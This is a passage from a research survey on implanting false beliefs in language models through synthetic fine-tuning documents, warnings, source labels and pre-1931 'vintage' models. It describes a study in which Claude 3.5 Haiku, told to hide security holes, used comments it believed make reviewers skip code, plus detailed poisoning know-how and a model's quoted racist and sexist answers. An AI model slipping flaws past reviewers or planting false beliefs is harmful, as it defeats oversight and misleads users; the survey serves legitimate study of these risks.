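Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it, and revision had been removing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less. The mistake suggested that consistency between documents matters a lot.

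Slocum and colleagues then tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News reports |
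| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all, for roughly $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, normally with one false claim per model.

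Slocum and colleagues also tried two other ways of implanting the claims. One was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Claude wrote 20 versions, and they used the most convincing one. The other was AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly so that the model links a subject to a new answer.

### How deeply the models believed

The prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false claims in tasks that never mentioned them, except for some of the egregious claims. A model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another had trained on documents in which an invented researcher discovers that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to fix a trading program, it built the effect into the code and cited the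 researcher. The documents were all in English, but the fine-tuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others.

Warning the models that their recent training had included something false changed the prompted models' answers substantially but the fine-tuned models' answers only slightly. In debates with a second model, the fine-tuned models often argued back using details from the invented world.

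More reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in the false claims either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, produce up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning about a claim and whether it fitted other known facts. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. One answer included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was right. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones.

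Belief broke down mainly on the egregious claims, and it did so unevenly, as with the inverse cube law that a model used in calculations but rejected in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues found a stranger case with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. They also gave it instructions to hide security holes in its code. The model sometimes used such a comment to do so, although when it saw descriptions of the true and false versions side by side, it nearly always recognised the claim as false. (Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so the fine-tuning wasn't necessary.)

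The models' internal states showed a similar dependence on plausibility. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting machine-written training text.

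This linear probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all the false ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It therefore could not reliably distinguish implanted falsehoods from facts when the claims were plausible news.

### What made a claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered. They started with poor documents, which contained contradictions, vague statements and unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Belief rose considerably when the documents agreed with the universe context or stated the claim more clearly. Making them more realistic raised belief much less.

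Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. With the invented countries and capitals, repeated direct statements similarly taught models the answer but gave them little ability to reason from it.

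Slocum and colleagues also compared training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, though egregious claims needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked nearly as well as using a large set once for plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. When they replaced 40,000 documents about the code comment with repeated training on 2,000, the share of false answers to open questions fell from 80 to 50 percent.

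How plausible the model found a claim before training was a good predictor of how well training would instill it. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and averaging the log probability of the false option. This average accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of the later tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

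Slocum and colleagues rewrote the finished documents to vary the apparent credibility of the sources, attributing the claim to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. This made no clear difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

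A careful reader would give more weight to a claim from a famous university than to one from an unknown source. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models can learn to favour trustworthy-looking documents, so the result is a little surprising. The experiment's design may partly explain it, since all the synthetic documents in a run supported the same claim and the model couldn't make better predictions by working out which sources to trust.

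### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tried much stronger context. They began every synthetic document with a statement that somebody had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

Both warnings lowered belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Even if each of the 40,000 articles about Dustin Johnson opened by saying the story was false, the model could still believe it about as firmly as without the warning.

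More conspicuous warnings did no better. One labelled each document a fake from "Makebelievistan", but this again did not reduce belief in the more plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues then replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant, and put the warning in either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Warnings in the question worked slightly better, but only on the egregious claims.

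The model could understand the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and concluded that they were false. The original Llama model also rated many of the documents without warnings as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning, the method used to teach it the claims, had no effect on how much it believed them.

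Instructing the model to pretend did keep it from believing the false claim. In this version, the training conversations began with a system prompt that set out the false story, said that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. The assistant in the conversations did so. When Slocum and colleagues tested the model without the system prompt, it did not believe the claim. The table shows that the format mattered here.

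| What the training text contained | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a short or detailed warning | Belief fell | Little or no effect |
| Conversations with a warning | Belief fell | No effect |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No belief | Belief fell on the side-by-side comparison |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | No belief | No belief |

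### Why the warnings may have failed

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. During training, the model may not use its ability to spot an untrustworthy document, or it may detect that the document is false and learn the claim anyway. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Using a truth probe to measure the model's internal state as it reads a labelled document would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the probe doesn't classify the claim as false despite the warning, that supports the first explanation. If it does, and the model still comes to believe the claim after training, that supports the second.

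Sutradhar and Roger use a Jacobian lens, a tool that might suit this test. It translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, and they count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" come up. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt produced a clear signal. Researchers could look for the same signal when a model reads labelled training documents, then strengthen it artificially during fine-tuning. If this reduced the model's belief in the false claims, it would suggest that the model had been failing to use the warning.

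The loss function permits both outcomes. The model could fit the labelled documents in either of two ways:

- learn that P(claim | warning) is high and leave P(claim | no warning) unchanged
- raise both P(claim | warning) and P(claim | no warning)

Both solutions give the same loss on the synthetic documents because the claim never appears there without its warning. The ordinary web pages hardly mention the subject, so the second solution doesn't raise the loss there either. Training might produce the second solution because the claim is easier to associate with its subject than with a warning hundreds of tokens earlier, although nobody has tested this directly.

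Another part of Slocum and colleagues' method fits that account. Without precautions, their models kept bringing up the implanted subject. A model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues started every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they did not train the model to predict. Together with the added web pages, the tag greatly reduced the stray mentions without much effect on belief. The model had learned from the tag when to raise the subject, but it still believed the claim without the tag.

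Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend worked because it gave the model a separate role, so training could attach the false claims to that role and leave the usual truthful assistant unchanged. This resembles Andreas's idea that a language model represents the beliefs of different authors. A news article with a warning on top provides no such role, since its author still writes as if the story were true.

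These results don't show that models come to believe a myth by training on articles that debunk it. The documents in the experiment gave a brief warning and then treated the claim as established for hundreds of tokens, while a debunking article argues against the claim throughout. A retraction notice is a weaker signal than these warnings in one respect, because it often appears in a separate document from the claim.

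Labels can also do the opposite of what their wording suggests, because a model learns what a label means from the text that follows it. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the label was a "facts" tag containing a false fact, and the documents after it assumed the fact was true. As the number of training facts grew, the model more often used new tagged facts without citing the prompt. This rate rose logarithmically and had already reached 65 percent after 100 training facts. The Jacobian lens no longer showed the model treating these new facts as false.

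The exception was events after the model's training data ended, which the model more often attributed to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using a tagged fact without mentioning the tag. This increased measured belief further, but they warn that a measure becomes less trustworthy when a model is trained on it.

### True and false statements in competition

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning text contained little or nothing to contradict the false claims. For *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka instead mixed true and false statements about the same facts. They used 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger. The training text presented the answers in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts, academic papers and social media.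 They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different proportions of false text.

| Share of training text giving the false answer | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, but the detailed results show that it applies only at the top of that range. Typically, 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither version, so the correct answer was probably still slightly ahead at equal doses, perhaps because of what the models had learned in pretraining.

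The models usually kept giving the right answer for a long stretch of training, then switched quickly. When all the training text was false, their answers began to shift visibly after about 1,000 steps. In Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers as training continued, but they gave more unclear answers than in English instead of settling on the false one.

Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that claims against basic knowledge are hardest to implant. The choice of wrong answers may explain the difference. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka chose substitutes that were easy to believe, and replacing a cheetah with a tiger contradicts less of what a model has learned than changing the law of gravity does.

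The highest doses also damaged the models. Early in training, a model asked to justify a false answer might explain coherently that helium has four protons. Later, it repeated the false answer but gave fragments and loops of text instead of a justification. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test fell sharply, but they fell far less in a control run without false statements. Some of the results at 90 and 100 percent may therefore come from a model that has stopped working properly.

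### Stating a claim without believing it

A model can learn to give a false answer consistently and still make little use of it. Tian and Rizoiu showed this by training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country, and then testing them with a guessing game. In the game, a simple program had to pick the country's capital from eight city cards. It asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and chose the card that best fitted the answers.

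In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Slocum and colleagues' models used their false claims much more widely. Those models were trained on much more varied documents, which may explain some of the difference, though the tests and models differed too.

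Correcting the false answers didn't reliably repair the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model further on the true capitals until it preferred them in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons. The program then found the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. It found the right card 88.4 percent of the time with a model that had the same further training but no earlier training on the false statements. When the earlier training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, the figure after correction was 82.7 percent. The correction experiments used few runs, so it isn't clear how general these results are.

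Training a model to give answers that it still represents as false may also change its behaviour on other subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. They then asked the models unrelated questions and counted "misaligned" replies, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning ones.

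After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4 percent of replies were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the most extreme errors. The training answers contained nothing harmful. The models gave wrong answers when replying in their own words but still favoured the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then implanted false versions of 12 recent news events, one at a time. They wrote the training answers in two ways. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which it had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so only the questions and answers remained. To measure how far the model still believed the truth afterwards, they used a truth probe:

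surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive number means that the probe still ranks the true version higher. Among models trained on the first set, remaining belief in the true version correlated at 0.96 with misaligned replies on one group of questions and at 0.77 on another. The second set produced deeper belief in the false outcome and, for 11 of the 12 events, less misalignment. A consistent context thus helped a falsehood replace the truth, much as it did in Slocum and colleagues' documents.

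The instruction to assert a falsehood resembles Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend, but *Knowingly Wrong* left it out of the training text. Its model was therefore trained on false answers with nothing to explain them, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model could connect the false answers with the instruction. Keeping the instruction in the training text might have prevented some of the misalignment, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't test synthetic document fine-tuning.

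### Does narrow training resemble pretraining?

Critics can reasonably object that fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents about one claim is very different from pretraining. In Slocum and colleagues' runs, half of all documents concerned the false claim. Those documents, at 20 million tokens, would make up about 0.0003 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. They would be scattered among documents on many other subjects, some of which would probably contradict them. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training text corrects the false claim.

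Slocum and colleagues found signs that the narrowness of the training data matters. When they fine-tuned a small model on synthetic documents alone, the changes in its activations reflected the implanted subject even on unrelated web pages. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, models often named the false claim.

Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Their model trained on thousands of different facts largely kept that ability. Some of what looks like belief in one claim could therefore be a reduced ability to tell what is real. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Jacobian lens showed that the single-fact models still treated other false facts as false.

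Other results suggest that the method isn't too far from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues report that synthetic documents taught models about true recent events about as well as real documents did, and sometimes better. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment also used much less false text. In it, 100 passages based on misleading Facebook posts made up 1.76 percent of 256,000 training tokens, which is still thousands of times larger than 0.0003 percent. In 15 of 36 answers, the resulting models asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the questions never mentioned arson.

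The tests also may not measure belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted claim could be playing a role or believe the claim only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats part of Wang and colleagues' work, treats measurement as the main problem because models have loose collections of belief-like tendencies instead of well-defined beliefs.

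Slocum and colleagues partly answer the first worry. They prompted an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did this well on direct questions but mostly dropped the claim when asked to examine its own reasoning, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept theirs. So the fine-tuned models were probably not pretending.

The objection about narrowness is most serious for the experiment with warnings. Pretraining data would contain many labelled falsehoods on different subjects, alongside unlabelled documents that state the truth about them. A model could predict this text better by learning what the labels mean. Slocum and colleagues' models were trained on warnings about only one claim, with no competing account of it, so they had little opportunity to learn what the warnings meant.

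## Training with the source attached to each document

A source label is useful to a model only if other training text shows how far to rely on that source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied this by fine-tuning Pythia models, mainly one with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases.

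### Learning which source to rely on

The training text contained definitions and questions. A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias, and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. The questions used only the alias. One might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions with two different tags, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the UK.
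2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. All of these definitions were correct, so only the tag distinguished the two groups.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs, and it was larger when the question asked only for the person's name. During training, the model had predicted both groups of definitions about equally well. The tag therefore seems to have affected how much the model used a claim rather than how well it memorised the words.

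Another version used imperfect tags. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's occasional errors more than the unreliable source's occasional correct definitions, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted those errors.

To find out why, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the weight changes that training on a definition would cause with those from training on questions about the same alias. The changes were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition improved the answers more. They couldn't establish why the changes were more similar. They also couldn't identify which tag an alias had come with by using a simple probe on the model's activations, so although the tag had affected what the model learned, the model probably wasn't retrieving it when it answered.

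The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and it disappeared when the person's name didn't come last in the definition. When the question asked for a name, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did even better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, though it didn't happen when they combined the two stages into one.

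"Reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source that repeats a widespread conspiracy theory could gain the same advantage, because plenty of other text would seem to confirm it.

This result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that attributing a false claim to famous institutions didn't make a model more likely to believe it, but their training text never rewarded the model for telling good sources from bad ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could learn from thousands of questions how reliable each tag was, and the tag was always the same string in the same place. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents per claim, which may have been enough to produce belief even if the model gave each document less weight, although they didn't test this.

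### Inferring a truthful author from the text

Ordinary documents have no reliability tags, but reliable publishers often resemble one another in style and in what they accept as fact. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group such publishers together and learn a general type of truthful author, called a persona. A model could then apply this persona to subjects on which it has seen little reliable text.

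One test used Alpaca, an early assistant model, and questions about common misconceptions from *TruthfulQA*. A probe given only the model's activations for the question, before any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65 percent. F1 balances false alarms against misses, and this score is better than guessing but far from reliable.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts, so it couldn't learn the test answers from the training answers. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets didn't make the answers more truthful, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

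But part of the gain may come from "no" often being the right answer on this test. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, a difference within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent.

To see where a persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic attributed to invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one corpus, some authors used the true meanings at least 80 percent of the time for every operator, and others at most 20 percent. In another, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group was generally truthful.

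The researchers then tested the model's predictions about how authors would use an operator it had never seen them use. With a truthful group in the corpus, the model predicted that an author who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong, because the most similar author in its training text had been wrong about that operator. Agreement between reliable sources across many subjects therefore seems to matter a great deal. Real experts often agree on fewer subjects, since a good medical journal, for example, publishes little about elections.

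In the corpus with a truthful group, probes could read both the true and the false result from the model's activations, whoever the author was. The model apparently computed both and then output one or the other depending on the author. This might explain why a little fine-tuning can make a model's answers much more truthful, since fine-tuning would only have to change which result the model outputs.

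However, Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator counted as true. Like Andreas's network, their model could distinguish the two groups without information about which was right.

### Labels that help models learn faster

Developers normally remove web pages' addresses before training. Keeping them might help models learn faster, let users steer a model by supplying an address, and make the model's beliefs more accurate. There is fairly good evidence for faster learning and steering, but much less for more accurate beliefs.

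Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives one reason to expect faster learning. It measured how many facts about invented people a model can store, counting them in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify them. A model could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter if each fact appeared 100 times.

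They then added low-value text, so that only an eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts was a twentieth of what it had been without the extra text. Even at 300 appearances, it was only a third of what it had been.

Putting one special token in front of every useful biography largely fixed the problem. When each biography appeared 100 times, capacity was now half of what it had been without the extra text, and with 300 appearances there was no loss. The token marks the people who will appear again, so the model can avoid using capacity on the others. This fits the finding by Gu, Lyu and colleagues that small models may store almost no biographies when too much of the text is ordinary web pages.

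The extra text that Allen-Zhu and Li call "junk" consisted of the same kind of biographies. It wasn't false, but it was repeated too rarely to be worth memorising. When they drew the extra text from only 1,000 people, so that it was highly repetitive, it did no harm. The token therefore marks text that is worth memorising, whether or not it is true, and would presumably do the same for a site that repeated one false story many times.

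Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose as the token on real web pages. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90 percent of training, they put the site's name in front of each document but didn't train the model to predict it. For the last 10 percent, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with names throughout averaged 50.3 percent across ten tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7 percent for a model given standard training.

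With the unlabelled final phase, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so training with labels took a third less data. Gao and colleagues then tried other labels on the same model.

| What came before each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| Site name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7% |
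| Full web address | 56.8% |
| A random string for each site | 56.7% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6% |

The most informative result is that the random strings worked just as well as real names, even though they contain no words such as "news" or "encyclopedia". The benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to concentrate on useful groups, or may simply organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. They didn't test which explanation is right.

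### When labels don't help

Later comparisons broadly support the speed gain but suggest it is less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages. They left the label off a random 10 percent of the text throughout training instead of using an unlabelled final phase. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Broad topic labels and quality scores brought no such gain.

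The gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 percent and the standard model 46.7 percent. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried Gao and colleagues' version, with the unlabelled final phase, and found no improvement over standard training. They note that they used different data, models and testing software from Gao and colleagues.

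A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores and topics did speed up training if they were detailed enough. Scores with at least ten times as many levels did about as well as web addresses. Combining the two brought no lasting benefit. Like Olmo 3's quality scores, these scores don't measure accuracy.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offers a likely explanation for why worked examples would matter. They trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Even when labels were used, half of the training strings had none. In the test, the model saw the start of an unlabelled string and had to complete it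 grammatically.

| Symbols shown | No labels in training | One choice labelled | Three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when they saw only five symbols. Probes showed that these models couldn't work out which rules applied from so little text, whereas the model trained without labels did much better. With longer prompts, the labelled models caught up, and those with one or three labelled choices sometimes did a little better. Apparently, a label saves the model from working out what kind of text it is reading, so the model gets worse at working this out from a few words.

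This matters for factual questions because people often ask them briefly and without naming a source. If models normally judge a text by inferring its author, as Joshi and colleagues propose, labelled training could weaken the skill they need when no label is present. But the artificial grammars are an extreme case, and Gao and colleagues' models did not have this problem after their unlabelled final phase, at least on average scores with worked examples.

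### Steering a model with a source

When a model has been trained with web addresses attached to its documents, adding an address to a prompt can also change its output. Gao and colleagues put the name of a real site before each question they gave their model, without including worked examples. On a test of common sense, the model answered 54.7 percent of questions correctly with no site name, 60.9 percent with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the name of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model also produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's name.

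Invented site names, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, can also help. Since no such site was in the corpus, the model must have responded to the words in the name. It may have inferred that a quiz question was coming rather than that the source was trustworthy. That would explain why suitable names raised the average score by only half a point when the prompt also contained five worked examples, which already show what kind of text to expect.

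Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi strengthened the effect by exaggerating the difference that a label makes. For each possible next token, they computed

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect when γ is 0 and its normal effect when γ is 1. The experiments mostly used 1.5. Topic and format labels worked well for steering even though they hadn't made training faster, so the label that best speeds up learning may not necessarily be the one that gives people the most control.

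In terms of the earlier mixture formula, steering selects one source's version of a claim instead of the blend. This can be very useful, but the person still has to decide which source to believe. Steering also doesn't change the model's output when nobody names a source.

A model can also be trained to label the source of its own answers. The model in *DebugLM* (2026) learned to tag each response with the dataset behind it, and was right more than 95 percent of the time on average. But a program that only compared wording got 94.4 percent. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and common misconceptions, so the model may have recognised the subject without retaining any record of where it learned the answer. A correct tag would help developers find the origin of a false answer, but it wouldn't prevent the model from giving that answer.

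### Whether labels make beliefs more accurate

The standard tests offer little evidence that labels improve accuracy more than additional training would. Gao and colleagues' labelled model scored 38.5 percent on *TruthfulQA*, up from 35.2 percent. However, the standard model trained on 50 percent more text reached 37.8 percent, and so did a standard model trained on better-selected pages. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the labels added 0.2 points. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so chance could account for differences of this size.

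*MAPLE* tests this more directly, with questions whose right answer depends on where they apply. A model may say the school year starts in September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia. The project trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models received each article's web address, country and continent before its text, and others received only the text.

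The researchers then collected 1,700 questions, each with different right answers in two countries. They asked every question twice, naming one country and then the other in a heading before the question. A model passed if its preference between the two answers was right both times:

- p(answer A | country A) > p(answer B | country A)
- p(answer B | country B) > p(answer A | country B)

A model that ignores the country always fails, because it ranks the same answer higher both times. The comparison is fair because all the models in the table received the country during the test and differed only in whether they had trained with labels.

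| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped by only two or three percentage points, and each model was trained only once. Tripling the model's size helped far more. Even the best model failed to switch correctly on about three quarters of the questions.

Further tests measured how well the models predicted news articles. Web addresses alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full labels, probably because they often reveal both the country and the publisher. Labels can help a model connect a fact with a place, but they couldn't make up for the loss when the researchers removed a whole continent's articles from the training text.

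*MAPLE* concerns facts that are all true somewhere, whereas the SMeL Test, described earlier, concerns unreliable sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman had models write factual summaries from the labelled documents as well as answer questions. The table shows how often the models failed at each task to keep to the reliable source, or to say they didn't know when there wasn't one. The documents were in the style of the *New York Times* and of a fan fiction site.

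| Task and relevant documents | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Answer a question on which the newspaper and fan fiction disagree | 28.3% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Summarise the newspaper and fan fiction | 45.7% | 10.0% | 56.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the two reasoning models, were fairly good at choosing between conflicting figures. They were worse at leaving out a claim that no other document contradicted, and when writing summaries, o3 left out such claims less often than GPT-4o. Newer models may do better.

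In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, but its final summary mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often made correct judgements like this early on and then lost track of them.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining with source labels might teach models to act on these judgements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results with tags give some reason to think this could work, but no experiment described here has tried it with real sources that differ in reliability. To test it, researchers could put a false claim only on pages from sites that are often wrong elsewhere in the corpus, train one model with the site addresses and another without them, and then ask both about the claim without naming a source. If the model trained with addresses believed the claim less,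 the labels would have made its beliefs more accurate. If it repeated the claim less often only when the prompt named a reliable site, the labels would just have made it easier to steer.

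## Models trained only on text from before a given year

Researchers can also change most of the claims in a corpus at once, rather than just label their sources, by training a model from scratch only on text written before a chosen year. Such a "vintage" model learns the mistakes of its period and almost none of the later corrections, so researchers can use it to study what happens when a whole corpus shares an error.

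### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In April 2026, it was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

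Talkie's developers also trained a twin model on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. According to talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training. They must therefore have processed about the same number of tokens, so the corpus is the main difference between them.

Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

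### What talkie treats as true

When the blogger brontosaurusrex (2026), in *Will man ever fly around a moon?*, put that question to talkie, it replied that no one anticipated the possibility. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* describes a test in which talkie called films with sound overrated and predicted that they would never replace silent ones. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, with steamships taking ten days between London and New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. (The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so this forecast was out of date even then.)

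The model's answers about society are harsher. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It said no, and added that Black and white people should be kept separate. They also quote it calling women intellectually inferior to men. It stated both views plainly, with no hint that anyone disagreed.

A model can evidently repeat its period's errors without qualification, because the text that would expose them is missing from its training data. Models trained on today's web presumably repeat some of today's undiscovered errors in the same way, and their developers can't test for these errors because they share them.

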